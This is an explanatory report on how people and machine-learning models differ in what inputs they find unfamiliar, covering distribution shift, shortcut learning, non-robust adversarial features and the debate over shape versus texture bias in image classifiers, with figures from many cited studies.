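# When people and AI models find different inputs unfamiliar

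## What "unfamiliar" means for a person and for a model

Machine-learning models learn to make decisions from examples, and they are generally most reliable on inputs that resemble those examples. The people who use a model seldom know what the examples were, so they judge an input by how it looks to them. A picture that looks normal seems safe to give the model, and one that looks strange makes them cautious. This judgment can be wrong because a person and a model may respond to different properties of the same input.

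Suppose a clinician opens a chest X-ray from a hospital in another city, and it looks like thousands of others. A program that screens for pneumonia receives the same file, but all the X-rays it learned from came from other hospitals. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, explain that such sources can differ in their detectors, exposure settings, positioning of patients, the software that shrinks images and adjusts their contrast, and the patients themselves. They trained a network to identify which public collection an X-ray came from, and its accuracy was near perfect. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) notes that radiologists can see differences in X-ray texture between manufacturers or scanners. But the clinician is looking for disease, and a slightly different texture is no reason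 to find the image strange.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A model's *training distribution* is the population of inputs its training examples came from, including how often each kind of input occurs. For the pneumonia program, it is the X-rays taken at the training hospitals, with their particular shares of elderly patients and pneumonia cases. An input or set of inputs is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is improbable under the training distribution, so the same X-ray can be OOD for one program and common for another. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for programs that detect OOD inputs, defines the term relative to a stated reference distribution.

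A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it now receives. It can occur even when no single input is OOD. If pneumonia becomes twice as common one winter, the program still receives the same kinds of X-rays it was trained on, but in different proportions.

Researchers usually distinguish a *semantic shift*, where new kinds of thing appear, from a *covariate shift*, where familiar things appear in a new form. A brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network that learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably cope with cats and dogs in colour (a covariate shift), but it cannot correctly label a fish if its training included no fish (a semantic shift).

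*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both kinds of shift formally, for an image x with correct label y. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but the relation between image and label stays the same, P_train(y|x) = P_test(y|x). Under semantic shift, the training and test data have no labels in common. The X-ray from the new hospital is mainly covariate shift, since "pneumonia" means the same thing there. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes, so an input can shift along both at once. For example, a driving system trained on daytime scenes may encounter its first bicycle at night.

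According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, most papers use "out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs" to mean inputs from new categories. A claim in a product description that a tool "detects OOD inputs" may therefore have no bearing on what happens at a new hospital.

Neither kind of shift corresponds to how odd an input looks. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues separate appearance from meaning. They generate "Shifted" images, which look different from the training images but belong to the same classes, and "Near OoD" images, which look similar but belong to none of those classes. They measured appearance with a network-based score that tracks human judgement well, but it is still an estimate of what people would say.

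### Why people have no training distribution

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that it has no clear meaning to ask whether an input is out of distribution for a clinician, as one would for a model. A model's training set is finite and somebody controlled what went into it, so one can at least in principle ask how probable a new image is under it. A person has a lifetime of varied experience, with no record of what it contained or how often. Xu and colleagues therefore use behaviour instead, and score a distortion by how far it lowers people's accuracy.

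In this report, an input *looks unfamiliar* when a person finds it odd or hard to recognise. A thoracic radiologist and a family doctor may disagree about whether the same image looks unfamiliar, even though the model's training distribution is the same for both of them.

### What each of them goes by

In a simplified picture, a model's output depends on some features of the input, f(x), and a person judges the input by other features, g(x). The input is novel to the model only if f(x) is unlike the values produced in training, and novel to the person only if g(x) is unlike what that person is used to. If f and g were the same, the person's surprise would be a fair guide to whether the input is novel to the model. When they differ, a change to the input can alter f(x) but not g(x), so the person notices nothing. It can also alter g(x) but not f(x), so the person worries even though the model's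 output stays the same.

Real features are more complicated than this. A network computes thousands of numbers in successive layers, and what a person attends to varies with the task. Still, researchers can inspect f. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then gave it dogs. Anyone can tell that a dog is none of the three, so g was plainly novel. But f was hardly novel, because the network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. Nothing in its training had required it to tell the two apart. The researchers then applied an *OOD detector*, a program that scores how far an input lies from the training data and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Using the network's features, the detector reached an AUC of 0.537 on the dogs. *AUC* is the chance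 that a random positive case (here a dog) scores above a random negative one (here a picture from the training categories); 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

People also miss some differences between images. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), 20 volunteers tried to identify which of three web-image datasets a photograph came from. They could browse labelled training pictures for as long as they liked, and some noticed cues such as the white backgrounds common in one dataset, but most scored between 40 and 60 percent, where guessing gives 33. This suggests that g contains little information about a picture's source, even when people are looking for it. Rafferty and Rajan's X-ray result suggests that this information can easily enter f, though X-rays are a different kind of image.

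### A network that learned location instead of shape

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement.

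At least three rules would have produced that score. One is to go by shape. Another is to count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The third uses only location, since every star in the training pictures was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right.

More pictures of the same sort cannot show which rule the network follows, because all three rules give the same answers on them. To find out, one has to break each regularity separately. Varying the size of the objects, for example, would make the pixel count unreliable. When Geirhos and colleagues controlled for location, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location. If stars and moons appear equally often in every corner, a rule based on location is right only half the time.

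Shape is the *intended feature* in this task, the property people want the model to use. The location rule is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have inferred from its training pictures which rule people had in mind. Their medical example is a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise hospitals. It also shows why a model that relies on a shortcut can pass an *internal test*, which uses new cases from the training sources, but fail an *external test*, which uses cases from other sources, where the shortcut may no longer work.

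Suppose a star appears at the top left. For a person, g(x) is the outline of a star, and nothing about the picture is odd. For the network, f(x) is h × v = −1, which is not odd either, since every moon in training produced that value. The picture is still OOD, because no training picture had a star in that corner. The location rule gives the answer "moon", and neither the person's features nor the network's contain anything new that could have served as a warning.

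### New to the model is not the same as beyond it

Users ultimately need to know whether the model will be right. A model's *competence* is the range of inputs on which its error rate stays acceptable, and this range differs from the training distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They call the set of inputs that a model gets right its scope, and show that a model can be wrong on inputs from the training distribution and right on inputs from outside it.

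Guérin and colleagues' first illustration uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. A network classified 93.7 percent of the unaltered test pictures correctly. As they raised the brightness in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4 percent, then 55.2, then 37.9. There is no obvious step at which the pictures become OOD, and a monitor that rejected every brightened picture would have discarded many correct answers.

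Conversely, the same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 pictures it had trained on, which are as familiar to it as any input can be. Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every OOD picture and accepts all the rest. In at least half of their experiments with new categories, the detector accepted more than 7 percent of the inputs that the networks got wrong, because those inputs were in-distribution.

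In this scheme, a model can handle an OOD input if the features it uses survive the change. Geirhos and colleagues state this condition, and their toy network suggests a second, that the features must still indicate the same answer. The star in the wrong corner still had a location, but that location indicated "moon".

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) compared fourteen combinations of medical image dataset, task and scanner change, and model performance dropped in eleven. The average drop was largest for MRI and smallest for CT, with X-rays in between. A new image source is therefore a reason to expect some loss of performance, but a given model may not show any.

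Whether a new hospital's images count as unfamiliar to a model can also depend on how the model is used. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. For one of the networks, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings that NIH and Stanford shared. It rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on the findings that could be compared with Hanoi, though perhaps only because the labels there were cleaner. But a yes-or-no alarm also needs a cut-off score, and the cut-offs set on NIH data worked poorly at Stanford, where the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) that the network caught fell from 42.4 percent to 0.8 percent. The network still ranked edema cases above others with an AUC of more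 than 0.82, so it could have been acceptable for sorting a worklist but useless as an alarm.

One can also check whether each input contains the features a model needs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network that locates the corners of a runway in a camera image. It breaks the network's internal features into 512 components and separates those that track the runway from those that track haze, lighting or colour. A check that used 34 of the components flagged images outside the model's scope with an AUC of 0.96, though on an artificial test set. Such a check is useful because the network can fail to find the runway features in an image that meets every stated operating condition.

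### The four cases

An input can look ordinary or odd to a person, and it can be routine or new to the model. In the table, "new" means out-of-distribution (OOD).

| | Routine for the model | New for the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks ordinary** | A new patient's X-ray from one of the training hospitals | An X-ray from a hospital that supplied no training images |
| **Looks odd** | An X-ray crossed by tubes and drains, for a model that learned from intensive-care patients | A photograph brightened until it looks washed out, for a network that learned from normal exposures |

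The user can judge from appearance whether the model will find the image unfamiliar in the case of the X-ray from the training hospital and the washed-out photograph, but not the X-ray from the new hospital, which gives no visible sign of the problem. The image full of tubes looks unfamiliar, at least to someone who mostly sees outpatients, but it is familiar to a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital that contains many such images. Rafferty and Rajan, who describe the collection as intensive-care data, add that a model may come to associate the tubes with particular diagnoses, so it can still be wrong about this familiar kind of image.

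A model's confidence does not show whether an input is familiar to it. Geirhos and colleagues describe abstract patterns that were in no training set and that most people would not recognize as any object, yet standard networks label them "guitar" with high confidence.

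## Why models pick up features that people ignore

The network that sorted stars from moons by location could equally have used shape, since both rules fitted its training pictures. Several rules usually fit a model's training data, and people tend to think of only one. A list of the features a model could be using therefore has to include some that don't seem sensible.

### Which rules pass which tests

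Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Each group in the table is a subset of the one above it.

| Group | What the rules get right | Example with stars and moons |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Possibly nothing | Answer "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel |
| Rules that fit the training data | The training pictures | Memorise every training picture with its label |
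| Rules that also pass an internal test | New pictures with the same arrangement | Go by location, or count white pixels |
| The intended rule | Pictures with other arrangements too | Go by shape |

Developers usually split a collection of data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the other. This catches a model that has only memorised the training examples, because the test examples are new to it. But a random split leaves the same patterns in both parts, so a model that relies on one of those patterns still passes.

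An internal test can distinguish two rules r and s only on inputs where they give different answers. The expected gap between their accuracies is therefore at most P_train(r(x) ≠ s(x)), the share of the training distribution on which they disagree. For location and shape in the star pictures, that share is zero. In a photo collection where cows and grass nearly always occur together, it might be 1 percent. A network that detects only grass would then score within one percentage point of a perfect cow detector. A larger internal test would measure the gap more precisely, but the grass detector would still appear successful.

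An external test helps only if it breaks the association between the feature and the right answer. Photographs from a second country will not show that a model recognizes cows by the grass if the cows there stand on grass too. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a good test set should differ clearly from the training data (whether or not a person can see the difference), have a well-defined right answer, and be hard for current models.

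People also overlook alternative rules because they assume a model that performs like a person also works like one. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost this apparent ability when the experimenters controlled for odour.

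### Predictivity and ease of extraction

Some rules that pass an internal test are much more likely to come out of training than others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, explain this with two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

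To vary the two separately, they built artificial data. Each example had a label, +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: a core feature z_c, whose sign matched the label 90 percent of the time, and a shortcut feature z_s, whose sign matched it at most that often. They multiplied each number by an amplification factor α and a random direction w, and added the results:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

The network received x, a list of 100 numbers. Raising α_s makes the shortcut larger in the input but adds no information about the label, so the best possible classifier would make the same decisions as before.

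Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, because two imperfect clues can be better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the best classifier for the same data, and defined the shortcut bias as reliance_model − reliance_optimal, on a scale from −1 to +1. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks favoured the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured the shortcut even when it was less predictive. This happened in one setting where the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time and the core feature 90 percent, but the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature.

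The bias grew with network depth. It was small in linear models, which can only add up weighted inputs, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units, a standard kind of nonlinear unit. Under several simplifying assumptions, such a network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which rises with predictivity. The network can therefore be more sensitive to a less predictive feature if that feature is amplified enough. In a linear network, amplification makes no difference.

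The same researchers also found the effect in pictures rather than lists of numbers, with a factor much less extreme than 64. Each picture contained a square, whose colour carried the core feature, and a circle, whose colour carried the shortcut. With a circle four times as large as the square, ResNet18, a common 18-layer image network, relied on the circle more than it should have, even when the circle was less predictive than the square.

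The researchers then used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. The kind of bird predicted the label correctly in 99 percent of the training pictures. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the networks misclassified more of the birds on the "wrong" background, and the increase was far larger than the best possible classifier would show. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all improved accuracy on these birds. This suggests that networks can rely on a background partly because it is large and colourful, and not only because it predicts the label.

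It is less clear how far this carries over to large pretrained models, which learn general features from a huge dataset before being adapted to a task. Hermann and colleagues took a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and trained only a new final layer on Waterbirds. Changes to the background still shifted which features the model relied on, although they report that pretraining helped. In language, Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT, an early pretrained model, scored above chance on a set of written arguments by detecting words such as "not". When other researchers removed such cues from the data, its performance dropped to chance. These results show that pretraining does not remove the preference, but both models are tiny by 2026 standards, so the results do not show how strong it is in current models.

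### The loss, the architecture and the data

Training adjusts a network to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor. In the star pictures, a network that has learned location already classifies every picture correctly, so its loss is close to zero and learning shape as well would hardly lower it.

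Other losses can push a network to use more of the available information. But Hermann and colleagues still found the bias when they trained their networks on squared error instead of cross-entropy, so changing the loss function is not enough to remove it. The way networks adjust their weights also matters. They learn in small steps, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this tends to favour simple functions. Relatively large steps favour simple patterns that many examples share, while smaller ones make it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise examples.

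The architecture determines which features are easy to extract. The star-and-moon network was fully connected, so every pixel had its own weights and location was easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that this would have prevented the location shortcut. It would not obviously prevent the network from counting white pixels. The architecture can therefore justify ranking some candidate features lower, but seldom all of them.

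More training data helps prevent memorisation, because a network cannot easily store a pattern that keeps changing. But more data from the same sources will not remove a shortcut, because a shortcut is a real pattern in the data. If a million more photographs come from the same sources, the cows in them will also stand on grass, and the network will get a million more examples in which the grass rule works. Geirhos and colleagues say that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many shortcut opportunities.

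It helps to include data in which the shortcut and the intended feature appear separately, such as pictures of cows on beaches and of empty meadows. But someone has to identify the shortcut first, and removing it may leave others that carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool at Amazon that learned from past decisions to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges.

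### Features people disregard and features they cannot perceive

Some features that people ignore are easy to see, such as the grass behind a cow or a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray. People disregard them because they know that grass does not make an animal a cow. A network that learns only from pictures and labels does not know this. Geirhos and colleagues mention a network that labelled a green hillside without any animals as a herd of grazing sheep. People also use context, and they react faster to an object in its usual surroundings, but their answers suffer much less than a network's when the context is missing.

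Other features are too faint or too fine for people to notice, such as slight variations in brightness from one pixel to the next. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) created a visible shortcut and a subtle one, using pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The visible shortcut was a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other. The subtle one was a weak noise pattern spread over the whole picture, different for each class.

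Dagaev and colleagues added a shortcut to only 30 percent of the training pictures, so a network had to learn something else for the remaining 70 percent. Ordinary training still produced networks that relied on the shortcut, whether it was a coloured line or noise. Their accuracy was very high when the shortcut matched the class, and low when the researchers put one class's shortcut on pictures of the other class. A person checking the pictures would have spotted the coloured line fairly quickly, but probably not the noise.

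To find visible features that a model might be using, people can look through the training examples of one class and note what else they have in common. One candidate is an object's surface texture, which people see but rarely classify by. Finding features that people cannot perceive requires a program.

Dagaev and colleagues look for shortcuts in a dataset by training a very simple network on the same task as a large one. If the simple network does almost as well on a problem that ought to be hard, the data may contain an easy shortcut. They tried this on handwritten digits whose colour depended on the digit. The simple network's accuracy was within 0.029 of a 56-layer network's. The large network scored 0.999 on the coloured digits but only 0.384 on digits without the colour cue.

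The gap was wider on a harder set of photographs with an artificial texture shortcut, where accuracy was 0.701 for the simple network and 0.880 for the large one. On the ordinary photographs, accuracy fell to 0.085 and 0.414. A small gap is therefore a warning sign, but a model may still rely on a shortcut when the gap is moderate. The method can also miss shortcuts that only a deep network can extract, and a small gap is weak evidence of a shortcut if the task really is easy.

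### Defects or real signal?

Much of what researchers know about imperceptible features comes from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. For example, a network may classify an altered picture of a dog as a cat, even though the picture still looks like a dog to a person. Many researchers regarded this as a defect in the network, perhaps caused by overfitting or by the enormous number of possible images.

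Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued instead that the alterations can change patterns that really do predict the label. They treat a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each input x. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst small change δ that the rules of the attack allow:

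E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* helps a model classify ordinary inputs, but a tiny change to the input can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't favour a dog's ears over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "dog" equally well.

To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled to people. They altered each picture's pixels slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen target class, then labelled it with that class. A picture that still showed a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

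With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. Gabriel Goh objected that the small alterations may also have carried traces of features that people can see. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving every class a fixed target, so that all dogs might be labelled "frogs". A network that learned the visible shapes would then get nearly every ordinary picture wrong, because those shapes were consistently paired with the wrong class. The network trained on these pictures still got 43.7 percent right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

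These results are hard to explain unless the alterations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures and predict their labels. But this may not be true of every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for alterations that fooled one network but left ten similar networks correct. These alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for standard ones. When he used them in the fixed-target experiment, the resulting network got only 2.5 percent of ordinary pictures right, because it had learned to match the visible shapes with the wrong labels.

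Nakkiran's results with standard alterations are also less clear-cut than those of Ilyas and colleagues. His network gave 23.7 percent of ordinary pictures the correct label and 40.4 percent the shifted label, which fits the visible shapes. Under a different limit on the size of the alterations, it gave the correct label for 33.2 percent and the shifted label for 27.3 percent. Whether a network relies more on the imperceptible pattern or the visible shape thus seems to depend on how strongly the alterations bring out the pattern.

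In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs, and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing bugs will not be enough as long as networks also learn useful patterns that are easy to disturb.

Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure how many attacks change real patterns in the data and how many exploit quirks of one network. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different random starting values. An alteration that also changes the outputs of the other four has probably changed a real pattern; otherwise, it exploits a quirk. When each colour value could change by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6 percent of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network hardly affected the others. When the limit was 8 steps, the share was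 0.2 percent. The method assumes that networks with the same design learn much the same features, and Crawford and colleagues tried it only on two small-image datasets.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, raise a different objection by asking whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary training with labels. They made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones, and trained networks on each set using four methods. Three of the methods learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific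 to one way of training.

This is good evidence that non-robust features are narrower than the shape of an animal. It does not show that they fail to predict labels, and Li and colleagues extracted them from networks that had learned from labels. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests there may be more than one kind of non-robust feature. Some respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are bound up with patterns people can recognise, while others respond to artefacts of the dataset.

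A feature that people ignore can be predictive throughout the training distribution and still cause errors when the model is used elsewhere. The relabelling experiments tested networks on new pictures from the same collection, so they did not test whether the patterns would still predict well with a new camera or a different way of compressing files. If the patterns would fail under such changes, they are shortcuts, however well they predict on the original collection, but if they would hold up, the model might have found something that people miss. Geirhos and colleagues note that this may be desirable in medicine, where the aim can be to do better than human judgement.

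### Questions to ask of each candidate feature

1. How well does the feature predict the label in the training data when used alone?
2. How easy is it to extract? Large areas, strong colours and fixed positions deserve suspicion, and so does a task on which a very simple network does nearly as well as the real one.
3. In how many training examples does the feature disagree with the intended one? If there are almost none, neither the training data nor an internal test can separate them.
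4. Could a user see the feature, and would that user have any reason to look at it?
5. Does the feature have a reason to go with the label, as a sign of disease does, or did the two come together through the way someone collected the data?
6. What could change the feature in use while leaving the correct answer the same: a new camera, other software, another location?

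## Testing which features a model uses: texture, shape and colour

To find out which candidate features a model uses, a tester has to change them and see whether the model's answers change. For models that classify photographs, most of these tests concern shape, texture and colour. A tester can make an image in which two of these features indicate different classes and see which one the model's answer matches, or remove a feature and measure how much accuracy falls.

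### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and people on pictures with little or no texture, such as black silhouettes and drawings of edges. The CNNs did much worse than people. But they had trained on photographs, so they may have failed because these pictures were out of distribution (OOD) for them, not because they needed texture. The researchers therefore made pictures that were closer to photographs but whose shape and texture indicated different answers.

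1. They collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, elephant and bottle. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.
2. A style-transfer program redrew an object with the surface of a texture picture, producing, for example, a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures.
3. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that no answer was right or wrong. The networks classified the same pictures.
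4. The score counts the answers that match the shape (n_s) and those that match the texture (n_t), and ignores the rest:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

People scored 95.9 percent, while AlexNet scored 42.9 percent, GoogLeNet 31.2, ResNet-50 22.1 and VGG-16 17.2. These networks date from the early and middle 2010s, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

The preference for texture depended on the training images, not just the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias was 81 percent. They suggest that a network can classify ordinary ImageNet pictures without using shape. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 percent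 of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but for only 10 percent when trained and tested on the painted version.

### Three objections

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) first object that the texture cue also carries colour and pieces of shape. One "bottle texture", for example, is a photograph of many bottles side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" may have recognised the outline of a bottle. Geirhos and colleagues allowed such images because they defined texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, which can contain small repeated objects.

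*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) supports this objection. Networks' accuracy on the texture cues correlated with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge drawings, which suggests that the texture cues also contained some shape information. Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. People may have followed shape so consistently in the original experiment partly because they could not tell what many of the textures were.

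The second objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it takes up much more of the picture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and retested 86 networks. Shape bias rose substantially, by about as much as it does after training on painted pictures. The networks had not changed, so the original scores partly reflect how much of each picture the texture filled.

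Burgert and colleagues' third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker. Their own experiment used written category names instead of icons, but it included no conflict pictures, so it did not measure how much difference the icons had made.

The score has problems too. Kim and colleagues point out that because it is a ratio, a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. When they let convolutional networks choose from all their labels, the top answer matched the shape in 4 percent of the cue-conflict pictures and the texture in 21 percent, so the score ignored about three quarters of the answers. Shape bias also rose as they stored ResNets' internal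 numbers with fewer and fewer bits, even though a separate measurement showed the networks becoming less sensitive to both cues.

### The suppression test

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network can prefer one cue in a conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures. They therefore removed one cue at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each:

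- To disrupt *global shape*, the overall outline of the object, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt *local shape*, the contours of its parts, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people viewed the photographs for 200 milliseconds each, and no one saw more than one version of the same photograph. They chose one of the 16 category names or "not clear". The networks classified the same pictures, and an answer counted as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 0.5. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

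| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5 | 21.7 | 76.1 | 85.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ViT is a *vision transformer*, a network that divides a picture into patches and combines information from all of them. CLIP uses the same design but learned to match pictures with captions.

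The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture. With a modern training recipe, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy without local shape. Smoothing out texture reduced the accuracy of the network with basic training by a fifth, but people's by only about 2 percent, so users who easily recognise a smoothed photograph may not suspect that the network will have trouble with it.

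### Problems with the suppression test

Most of the photographs were ones that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such pictures probably contain several strong cues, so a network that loses one can still use the others. Burgert and colleagues also ran the test across all 1,000 ImageNet categories, without selecting confident cases. On average, the networks kept 62 percent of their accuracy without texture and 24 percent without local shape. Removing local shape again reduced accuracy more, as it did in 88 percent of the categories, but the loss from removing texture was nearly twice as large as in the main experiment. Some of the difference may come from the harder task, which had 1,000 possible answers instead of 16.

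The alterations also differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that a bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left 52 percent of a picture's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18 percent of its shape. A larger drop after shuffling could just mean that shuffling removes more information.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They compared blurring, to remove texture, with a grid distortion, to remove shape, at strengths that made the categories about equally hard to separate. The networks then depended more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite, but the newer result may not be conclusive either, because blurring damages shape too. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, one setting of a similar blur left 35 percent of the texture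 and 66 percent of the shape.

Shuffling also adds straight seams between the pieces of the picture. To test the effect of the seams alone, Burgert and colleagues drew them onto the original picture without moving anything. With an 8 by 8 grid, the older ResNet-50 scored 54 percent with only the seams added and 7 percent after shuffling. Such seams are rare in most networks' training data, so some of the drop in score that looks like reliance on local shape may occur because the picture is out-of-distribution (OOD).

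This could also explain part of the improvement from modern training. Many recent recipes include CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another, so networks learn from pictures with straight seams. Burgert and colleagues mention that such training methods may resemble their alterations. Among the networks whose training settings they list, the four trained without CutMix kept 22 to 42 percent of their accuracy on pictures without local shape, and the eight trained with it kept 44 to 76 percent. The networks also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that CutMix helped.

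The choice of threshold made a smaller difference. When Burgert and colleagues took each network's top answer, the older ResNet-50's figure without local shape was 36 percent instead of 28 percent.

### Is "local shape" another name for texture?

Some of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues would count a patch of repeated bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outlines of the bottles as local shape. The filter Burgert and colleagues use is designed to keep strong edges, so it probably leaves in much of what Geirhos and colleagues meant by texture. Burgert and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on local shape in the cue-conflict tests.

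Shuffling the pieces of a 6 by 6 grid leaves the inside of each piece intact, and in a picture 224 pixels wide, each piece is about 37 pixels wide. A network that only collected evidence from much smaller patches should therefore keep most of its accuracy. But the older ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which suggests that it also used contours that run across the pieces, unless the seams caused most of the loss.

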